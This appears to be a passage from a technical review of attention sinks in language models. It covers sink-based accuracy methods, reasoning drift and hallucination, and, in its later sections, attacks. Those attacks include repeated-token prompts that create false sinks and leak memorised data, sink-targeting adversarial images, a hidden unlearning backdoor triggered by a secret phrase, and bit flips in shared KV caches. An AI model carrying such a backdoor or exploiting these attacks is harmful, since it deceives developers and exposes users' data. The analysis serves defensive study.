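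The table shows average accuracy on seven text-classification tests and seven multiple-choice tests. Auto-PASTA, the comparison method, raises attention to tokens that a language model has identified as important.

| Model | Tests | Unmodified | Auto-PASTA | ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classification | 59.6% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 58.8% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
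| Qwen-2-7B | Classification | 55.1% | 65.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Multiple choice | 63.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Classification | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Multiple choice | 60.1% | 60.3% | 62.2% |

Han and colleagues also ran ACT on Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised the two averages by only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 69.6% to 58.6%.

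The large classification gains came on tests where the unmodified model did poorly. In SUBJ, the model has to label sentences as subjective or objective, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.6% unmodified and 66.6% with ZeroTuning. A score below chance suggests that the model chose one label too often or answered in the wrong format, and a method tuned on labelled examples can correct that without improving the model's reasoning. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the gain was 1.4 points.

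A comparison with fine-tuning on BoolQ fits this reading. With the same 500 labelled examples, light fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.2%, ZeroTuning raised it to 82.4%, and the two together raised it to 83.6%. Since combining them added little, they were probably correcting many of the same errors. Han and colleagues also found that ZeroTuning corrects the model's low-confidence mistakes but not its high-confidence ones, so it is unlikely to help when the model has learned something false.

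### Why raising and lowering can both help

Whether more or less attention to the first token improves accuracy depends on the task. When Han and colleagues scaled this attention by the same factor in every head, increasing it helped on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Decreasing it helped on BoolQ and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They suggest that a stronger sink spreads the remaining attention more evenly, so a single negative word receives less of it, while a weaker sink concentrates attention on the relevant passage.

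Within a single head, the sink's weight doesn't affect the ratio between any two other tokens' weights, so this can't be quite right. It does change how strongly the head writes to the residual stream, as in the volume-control account. If a head gives the sink 90% of its attention, scaling the sink's weight by 0.5 multiplies the other tokens' contribution by 1.8, and scaling it by 1.5 multiplies their contribution by 0.69. If the sink has only 20%, the same factors give 1.1 and 0.91, so the method mostly affects heads that are nearly idle. Attention in later layers may become sharper or flatter in response.

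This makes it less surprising that both directions work, since turning a head up helps if it supplies evidence the task needs, and turning it down helps if it supplies something misleading. Han and colleagues strengthened the sink in individual heads by a factor of 1.5 and found that some heads did better and others did worse. Heads that did better were more common on SST-2, and heads that did worse were more common on MMLU. Scaling only one kind of head worked better than scaling every head. However, adjusting both kinds together was no better than adjusting one, so the effects of individual heads aren't simply additive.

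### Putting information into the sink

Two methods from 2026 are designed to use the attention that BOS already receives. Because of the causal mask, BOS normally contains no information about the prompt. If it held a summary of the prompt, the model could use that summary throughout a long answer.

In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) first tried replacing BOS's value vector with an average of the prompt's vectors, but the model then produced meaningless text. The no-op account predicts this, because idle heads rely on that value being small. In the first worked example, increasing the sink value's length from 0.05 to 1 would raise the head's output from at most 0.075 to about 1.

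SinkTrack therefore changes BOS earlier in the calculation. At every fifth layer, while the model processes the prompt, BOS attends to the prompt's tokens or to the image instead of to itself. All other tokens work as usual. Later tokens gave BOS almost the same amount of attention as before, so this mainly tests what the sink carries.

The paper's two headline gains are much less impressive against a better baseline:

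- **SQuAD 2.0.** This test includes questions that the given passage doesn't answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.8% with SinkTrack, 21.6 points more than with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. But it scored 78.7% when it simply answered directly, so the useful gain is 1.1 points.
- **M3CoT.** This test requires several steps of reasoning about an image. Liu and colleagues report that SinkTrack raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.1% with chain-of-thought prompting to 66.9%. For the same model, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, measured 63.0% with chain-of-thought prompting alone and 62.7% with SinkTrack.

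Zhu and colleagues propose a simpler method, BOS Summary. While the model processes the prompt, it removes the causal mask at one layer for BOS only, so BOS can attend to the whole prompt. The method changes nothing while the model generates its answer. Each row of the next table shows average scores on four tests. All three sink methods use chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model and input | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
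|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 63.3 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 59.6 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 65.3 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 52.4 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

BOS Summary beat chain-of-thought prompting by 1.2 to 4.7 points. The largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B, and more than half of it came from two reading tests on which chain-of-thought prompting had lowered the score. The gains were smaller but fairly consistent on the tests that need more reasoning. Llama gained 4.1 points on LogiQA and 3.1 on MathQA, and the four image models gained 1.4 to 2.3 on M3CoT.

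The comparison with the other two methods is less trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues used a simplified ZeroTuning with one factor for all heads, chosen from five values on held-out questions. One of the five was 1.0, which changes nothing. Even so, ZeroTuning scored 59.2% on M3CoT with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 65.9% for plain chain-of-thought prompting. A slightly wrong factor seems unlikely to lower the score that much. SinkTrack scored almost the same, 59.5%, so something else in the set-up may have lowered both scores.

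BOS Summary also doesn't separate the effect of the sink's content from the effect of the attention it receives. The method did put information into BOS, since Zhu and colleagues could use BOS's vector alone to pick out the right prompt among 500 up to 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B. But attention to BOS also fell by 52 percentage points in that model, and by 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy improved more. The large drop may have happened because removing the mask in an early layer stopped the massive activation from forming.

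### Attention drift in long reasoning

SinkTrack and BOS Summary are meant to counter attention drift, in which a model attends less to the question as its answer grows. Some drift occurs simply because the text gets longer. A 200-token question followed by 9,800 tokens of reasoning makes up 2% of the text, so it would get only 2% of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Liu and colleagues show that BOS keeps its high share of attention while most of the prompt loses attention.

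Attention to the prompt is a poor measure of attention to the question unless it excludes the first token. Suppose the first token holds 60% of the attention throughout, while the share on the question, which makes up the rest of the prompt, falls from 20% to 5%. The prompt's total share falls only from 80% to 65%, although the question has lost three-quarters of its attention.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tracked how five reasoning models divided their attention between the prompt and the generated text. This measure doesn't separate attention to the sink from attention to the question. They also trained a classifier to recognise when reasoning had become repetitive. When it detected repetition, they moved the attention back towards its usual pattern. On prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the share of answers that ended in a loop from 37.0%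 to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%.

This is good evidence that the distribution of attention helps sustain loops, but the direction of the drift is unclear because the paper describes its measure as the prompt's share of attention, while its formula adds up the weights on the generated text.

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) introduces ATAR, a method in which the model writes one step of a plan, carries it out, and then writes the next. ATAR steers attention towards the question and the current step, more strongly when the model is less confident. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.9% on school maths problems and from 43.4% to 50.2% on harder ones. Tests that removed parts of the method indicate that the steering contributes much of the gain, in addition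 to the planning format. The paper cites attention sinks as one motivation, but the method targets the question and the plan, so the results support the idea that reasoning suffers when attention drifts from them without showing that sinks cause the drift.

### The end-of-thinking token

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a special token to mark the end of their reasoning before they answer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *SyncThink* that answer tokens attend mainly to this marker and only weakly to the reasoning itself. They also estimated how much each connection influenced the answer by multiplying attention weights by their gradients. In the maths problem they show, most of the influence passed through the marker.

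Unlike BOS, the marker comes after the reasoning, so it can collect information from all of it. A token that collects information and a sink can both receive high attention, but the gradient estimate suggests that the marker does more than absorb unused attention.

SyncThink uses the marker to decide when to stop reasoning. At each step $t$, it checks how high the marker ranks among the model's predictions for the next token, and inserts it if the rank is at or above a limit of

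$$t\, e^{-0.8H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty. At step 500, the marker has to be in roughly the top 225 tokens if $H$ is 1, but in the top 45 if $H$ is 3. Across four tests and three models, SyncThink averaged 62.0% with 656 tokens per answer, compared with 61.2% and 2,141 tokens for full reasoning.

This shows that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary for these questions. The model could still read the earlier tokens when it answered, so the result doesn't show that the marker stores the reasoning. A direct test would be to delete the reasoning from the KV cache after the model has processed the marker, then check whether the answers stay the same.

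### Shrinking the cache during reasoning

SyncThink shortens the reasoning, whereas cache compression discards parts of it while the model is still working. The cache experiments described earlier measured text prediction, retrieval of facts and answers about documents. Their findings may not hold for long reasoning, where losing one intermediate result can make every later step wrong.

A plain sliding window would eventually drop both the sink and the question, so researchers couldn't tell which loss caused a wrong answer. StreamingLLM keeps the sink but can still lose most of the question. Methods that rank tokens by accumulated attention might discard a number that the model calculated early and needs only once, much later. To measure the sink's own contribution, researchers would have to keep the question and all the reasoning in the cache and remove only the sink.

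### Do sinks cause hallucination?

In vision-language models, hallucination usually means describing something that isn't in the image. Some researchers blame sinks, because they think the model attends to meaningless image patches when it should attend to the objects. Zhang and colleagues, who studied image sinks in ten models, say that earlier researchers treated this attention as misplaced and either spread it over the rest of the image or changed it to reduce hallucination.

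The most direct support among the methods above comes from SinkTrack's results on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in an image. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, SinkTrack raised accuracy from 64.6% to 77.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 83.7% to 85.5% in the 7B model. In the two Gemma models, SinkTrack's accuracy was less than one point higher than that of answering directly. BOS Summary changed POPE scores by between −0.4 and +1.2 points compared with chain-of-thought prompting. These results suggest that extra information in BOS can sometimes prevent hallucinations, but they don't show that an ordinary BOS token causes them.

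The main objection is that image sinks can dominate an attention map without influencing the answer. As described earlier, removing them from four models left nearly all the answers unchanged. The test questions were about small visual details, so they don't measure hallucination directly. But if image sinks were taking attention that the models needed, removing them should have raised accuracy.

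Sinks can cause errors in software that uses a model's attention map to find the relevant part of an image. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that, when a model becomes uncertain, crops the most-attended part of the image and gives it to the model again. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the relevant object 78% of the time when the tool used the original attention map, and 10% of the time when it used a map with the sinks removed. Over 28 combinations of model and test, the tool raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 points with the sinks removed from the map. The model that wrote the answers kept its sinks in both cases.

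Some image sinks may have a real influence, as in Gemma-4. Zhu and colleagues also cite Jiho Choi and colleagues, who found that image sinks help a model represent the whole scene but reduce its precision on local detail.

### A test that would isolate the sink

None of these studies isolates the sink's effect on multi-step reasoning, because their methods also add information, tune the model on labelled examples or change attention to other tokens. Gated models don't isolate it either, since a gate does more than remove the sink.

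A better experiment would use one trained reasoning model and change only how its heads use the first token. The model would read the question normally, and the change would begin when it started to reason.

| Condition | Sink's own contribution | Contribution of other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Present | Normal |
| Sink's value vector set to zero | Removed | Normal |
| Sink hidden from later tokens | Removed | Multiplied by $1/(1-\alpha_s)$ |

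Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the model needs the information in the sink's value vector, and comparing the last two would show whether it needs the sink to keep the output of idle heads small. The earlier experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3-8B resembles the second condition, but it didn't measure how the damage varied with the number of reasoning steps.

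Testing whether attention sinks have a special role in long reasoning would require problems that differ mainly in length, and the analysis would have to account for accumulating errors. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time. If hiding the sink lowers the rate per step to 98%, the model completes all 20 steps correctly only 67% of the time, even though the effect on each step is the same in long and short chains. Only a larger drop than this would suggest that sinks have a special role in long reasoning.

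## Deliberate disruption of the sink

Someone who controls only the text of a prompt can't delete a model's sink but can create false ones. Repeating a single token many times created false sinks in four models from 2023 and 2024, and this kind of repetition can make a model switch to unrelated text. Researchers have also designed altered images and hidden training triggers that exploit sinks, though there is weaker evidence that the sinks themselves cause the effects of these attacks. An attacker who could change a model's weights might destroy the sink, but the main fault experiments on cached keys and values did not target it.

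### Text that creates false sinks

Some language models, when asked to repeat a word many times, do so for a while and then write something unrelated. Milad Nasr and colleagues reported this in 2023 and found that ChatGPT sometimes revealed memorised training data after it stopped repeating the word. Yona and colleagues attribute the failure to the attention sink. LLaMA-2's first attention layer distinguishes the first token because that token attends only to itself. A token deep inside a long run of copies attends almost entirely to copies of itself, so the layer gives it nearly the same output vector as a first token. The neurons that produce the massive activation then respond to the copies too, making the copies false sinks.

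A theorem in the same paper shows that the resemblance is hard to avoid. Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the vector of the last copy approaches the vector that the token would have if it were the whole input. In a single layer, softmax gives each token a weight of at most $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ depends on how far apart the scores can be. The opening tokens can therefore shift the attention output by at most

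$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. If all the scores are equal, ten opening tokens get only 1% of the attention against a thousand copies. The result extends to deeper models because each later layer turns small differences in its input into small differences in its output. It covers models whose position encoding affects only queries and keys, as rotary embedding does, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2.

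The theorem describes a limit, and a strong sink among the opening tokens could delay convergence well beyond any practical length. But a false sink only requires the first attention layer to fail to distinguish the two cases, and no token has a massive activation yet in that layer. In LLaMA-2, the convergence there was clear within 500 copies. The number of copies needed to produce a false sink ranged from about 450 in LLaMA-1 to about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some tokens never produced one in LLaMA-2, however often the researchers repeated them.

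Gu and colleagues' sink rates of zero for LLaMA and Mistral models are the extreme case, since their inputs contained nothing but copies.

It isn't obvious why false sinks should derail the output. If they have the same small value vectors as a real sink, idle heads can still attend to them with little effect. A more likely problem is that the massive activation swamps the rest of each copy's vector after normalisation, so later layers can't recover which word to repeat. Yona and colleagues also don't know how the failure leads to leaked training data. Their example of a leak is weak. After 50 copies of a word, Pythia-12B wrote a passage about 3D printing that paraphrased a page from its training data but did not copy it. All the models they traced needed far more than 50 copies to form a false sink, so sinks may have had nothing to do with that passage.

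### Filters and a repair

A filter that rejects long repetitions would miss some inputs that can disrupt the sink. In LLaMA-2, different heads of the first attention layer handle different groups of tokens, and two different tokens from the same group can disrupt a head much as copies of one token do. In the two examples Yona and colleagues give, the second token's vector reached 75% and 90% of the length of the first's. They did not measure how often such inputs disrupt a model's output or make it leak data, so the examples are stronger evidence of a gap in the filter than of a working attack.

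Their repair acts on the circuit instead. It leaves the sink neuron unchanged at the first token and holds it at an ordinary level everywhere else, so later tokens can't trigger the massive activation. They report that this prevents the divergence, but they give examples rather than a success rate. Scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points across five benchmarks and three models.

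Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for the two LLaMA models overall. But Mistral-7B scored 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on all five tests. The repair also prevents the sinks that form at punctuation in normal use, and Mistral forms sinks at more kinds of token than LLaMA2-7B does. That might explain Mistral's lower scores, although drops this small could also be due to chance.

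The repair removes the false sinks but not the convergence, so a repaired model may still be unable to tell 2,000 copies from 3,000. The newest model tested is Llama 3, from April 2024, and the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2. The results are good evidence of how the failure works in those models, but a weak basis for estimating how often it occurs in current ones.

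### Images that create new sinks

An attacker who controls an image can try to make sinks appear in the model's answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Mirage in the Eyes*, 2025) noticed that when vision-language models describe a picture, a token partway through the description often starts to attract most of the attention from later tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sink tokens were punctuation or other words with little content. Sentences after the sink matched the image less well than those before it. Wang and colleagues trace this to training data in which the answers first describe the image and then add loose associations.

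They altered images so that such a token would attract even more attention, changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range. GPT-4 then judged which sentences of each description were false. The table shows the highest share of false sentences across three strengths of alteration. The random-noise column uses the same three strengths.

| Model | Original images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
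| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

Before the attack, more than half of these models' sentences contained false statements, and the attack raised that share by 5 to 6 points. In MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, random noise caused most of the same damage. Images prepared with one model also changed the results of others, by −0.2 to +10.9 points. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points in GPT-4o mini and 5.3 points in Gemini 1.5 Flash, both commercial models.

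The attack leaves the first-token sink in place, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a model loses that sink. It also doesn't show that the new sinks cause the errors. The alterations were also optimised to make the chosen token's vector resemble the input as a whole, and any optimised change to an image might confuse these models more than noise does. A comparison with an equally strong attack that doesn't target sinks would settle this.

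One of the defence tests is hard to reconcile with the sink explanation. OPERA, an existing method, penalises the attention pattern of a sink while the model generates text. With OPERA in use, the attack still raised the share of false sentences from 50.3% to 55.9% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 43.7% to 60.8% in MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA detects only sinks that form naturally. Another possible explanation is that the attack works partly through a different mechanism. Stopping the answer before a sink appeared did reduce false content, but it made answers 45% shorter and cut their quality scores by 64%.

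### Triggers hidden during training

A person who trains a model has far more control over it than a person who prompts it. In unlearning, a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dishonest developer could release a model that seems to have forgotten the book but recalls it when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

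The phrase worked best at the start of the prompt, directly after BOS, and was less effective in the middle or at the end. On a test of verbatim recall, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.7 and an honestly unlearned version scored 0. The dishonestly unlearned version scored 0.02 without the phrase and 90.7 with it. On a set of news articles, the phrase raised verbatim recall less, from 0.8 to 40.7 under one unlearning method and from 22.7 to 33.6 under another.

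Shang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the opening position to attention sinks. As evidence, they set all attention to the first eight tokens to zero in the finished model, and verbatim recall with the phrase fell from 90.7 to 0.14. But the phrase starts at the second token, so this also hid most or all of it from the rest of the prompt, which would disable any trigger. Their other results are mixed. Late in the network, training increased attention to the phrase much more when the phrase came first than when it came in the middle. In ordinary backdoor training, however, where a trigger sets off unwanted behaviour and no unlearning takes place, the phrase worked about equally well in every position. If sinks amplified triggers in general, position should matter there too.

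In the same experiment, when the researchers zeroed attention to the first eight tokens, including BOS, the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell only from 60.5 to 58.0. By contrast, erasing massive activations in LLaMA2-7B had ruined the model. The difference may lie in how the researchers applied the mask. If they zeroed the weights after softmax, the other tokens' weights would not have grown, and idle heads would still have added little to the output.

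Whatever the explanation, an unlearned model can pass the standard forgetting tests and still contain the knowledge. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a trigger makes the model recall it, and publishing the results with the model.

### A defence based on sink strength

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face a related problem, because a customer's data may contain harmful examples. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use sinks to limit the damage. For each head $h$, they measure how much attention the strongest sink receives on average, first in text where a harmful request gets a harmful answer and then in text where it gets a refusal. The difference is

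$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

During fine-tuning, they add a penalty whenever $d_h$ is positive, which pushes heads to use the sink less on harmful answers than on refusals.

In their main test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, mostly school maths problems, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in. With the penalty, the model gave unsafe answers to 8.4% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23.1% after plain fine-tuning and 13.9% with the best rival defence. Its maths accuracy was 68.7%, slightly higher than after plain fine-tuning. At ten times the learning rate, its unsafe answers rose to 23.3% and its maths accuracy fell to 6.2%, while two rival methods did better on both measures.

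The defence works within a range of training settings, but the reason is unclear. Liu and colleagues propose that heads with positive $d_h$ are the ones that learn harmful behaviour, but when they raised the share of harmful data from 0 to 50% in a model trained with one of the rival defences, the number of such heads grew only from 553 to 580. They also switched off heads of each kind, but the paper gives contradictory results. One passage reports that disabling the positive heads makes the model more harmful, and others report the opposite. The penalty might help only because it shows the model examples of harmful answers and refusals throughout training. Replacing sink strength in the penalty with an unrelated attention measure would test that.

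### Faults in weights and caches

An attacker who can alter a model's memory can attack it without using its inputs. The super-weight experiments showed that deleting between one and six weights can ruin some models. Changing a single bit can shrink a number to almost nothing. A technique called Rowhammer can make such changes without permission to write to the memory. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Researchers have demonstrated this on graphics cards.

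Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, cite an attack in which flipping one bit in the weights destroyed a language model's accuracy. The collapse alone doesn't show that the flipped bit helped to build the sink, although super weights would be an obvious explanation.

Yamamoto and Matsuura target the KV cache. When many users' prompts begin with the same instructions, serving software such as vLLM computes the keys and values for those instructions once, and every request reads the same copy. The first token's key and value are in this shared block, so a fault there would reach every user of the application. They simulated faults in software on Qwen3-8B, flipping one bit of one randomly chosen 16-bit cached value in each of 2,400 trials. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost always stayed fluent, though some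 of its answers changed. Flipping the most significant exponent bit reduced the output to nonsense in 127 of 150 trials. The effect did not fade over 100 later requests.

A changed answer may still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, repeated the test with questions that have checkable answers. The table shows what happened to previously correct answers when the faulty bit changed a number by a quarter to a half.

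| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |

Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. Even without a fault, processing the same reasoning questions in different batches made 1.5% of the answers wrong. Such a flip is therefore a modest source of errors, and it is hard to notice because the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

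Neither study targeted the sink. The first spread its 2,400 faults evenly over 96 tokens, so about 25 would have hit the first token by chance, and the results don't separate these from the rest. We can estimate how much the position matters from the idle head in the first worked example. The sink there has about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, but its value vector is one-twentieth as long. Reversing the sign of a value changes it in proportion to its size, so the same fault would alter the head's output about seven times as much at the sink as at an ordinary token.

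Both studies flipped bits only in values. Faults in the first token's key might do a different kind of damage, because they would change how much attention the sink receives. But one flipped bit in the cache could not remove the sink from the whole model. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with eight sets of keys, so its cache holds 288 keys for the first token, and a single fault changes only one of them. The weights are a much better target than the cache, because the massive activation that shapes most of those keys comes from a few neurons in one early layer.

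*CacheTrap* (2025) deliberately targets a token that "encodes nearly the full input context", and flips one bit in the cache of a single request. The target can't be the first token in a left-to-right model, because that token never receives information from later ones.

Physical attacks on a shared cache also remain hypothetical. The attacker would have to run code on the same graphics card, and the card's error correction would have to be off or fail. In the work that Yamamoto and Matsuura review, nobody had placed a bit flip in a long-lived shared block. vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed fix because they considered the threat implausible. The fix computes a checksum for each shared block and verifies it before use. It caught all 120 simulated faults, with no measurable slowdown when the server handled one request at a time, and it would protect the sink along with the rest of the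 block.

### Whether gates and built-in sinks are safer

The open models in all these attack studies use ordinary softmax attention with no gate or built-in sink, so the experiments don't show how newer designs with these features would respond. How those designs work suggests that they move some weaknesses elsewhere and reduce others.

A learned sink score should help against repeated tokens, because it is stored in the weights and can't be reproduced by input text. The convergence theorem also no longer holds when a head has a learned score. Under ordinary softmax, a token alone in the input gives itself a weight of 1, and a long run of copies has a total weight close to 1, so the head's output is nearly the same in both cases. With a learned score of 5, a lone token that scores 0 gets 0.7% of the attention, while a thousand copies get 87%, so the outputs are very different. It is unclear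 whether trained models use this difference, particularly since some models with learned scores still seem to have sinks on their first tokens.

The theorem also applies to gated attention. The gate depends on the token's own vector, so as the vectors of the two cases converge, their gates do too. But gated models have much smaller massive activations, so a false sink should do less harm. The closest thing to a test is Kim and colleagues' experiment with an end-of-text marker, which shows that text can still create weaker sinks in a gated model.

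A model with a built-in sink still depends on having a sink, as the earlier removal tests by Xiao and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues showed. If a fault changed one head's learned score from 5 to 0, four irrelevant tokens that each score 0 would together receive 80% of that head's attention instead of 2.6%. An attacker could cause this by altering the weights, but not by sending prompts alone. That is an improvement for most applications, since far more people can send a prompt than can alter a server's memory.

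Depending less on any one token also protects a model. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models keep working, with some loss of performance, when researchers mask their sinks. The paper suggests two reasons: every token can attend to the whole text, and the model fills in only the tokens it is most confident about at each step, so it can postpone those that the missing sink affects most. Qwen2.5-Omni, a left-to-right model, lost only about 5 percentage points when Yoo and colleagues cut off most of the attention to its sink. The diffusion paper's claim that the same masking would make a left-to-right model fail completely is therefore too strong as a general rule.
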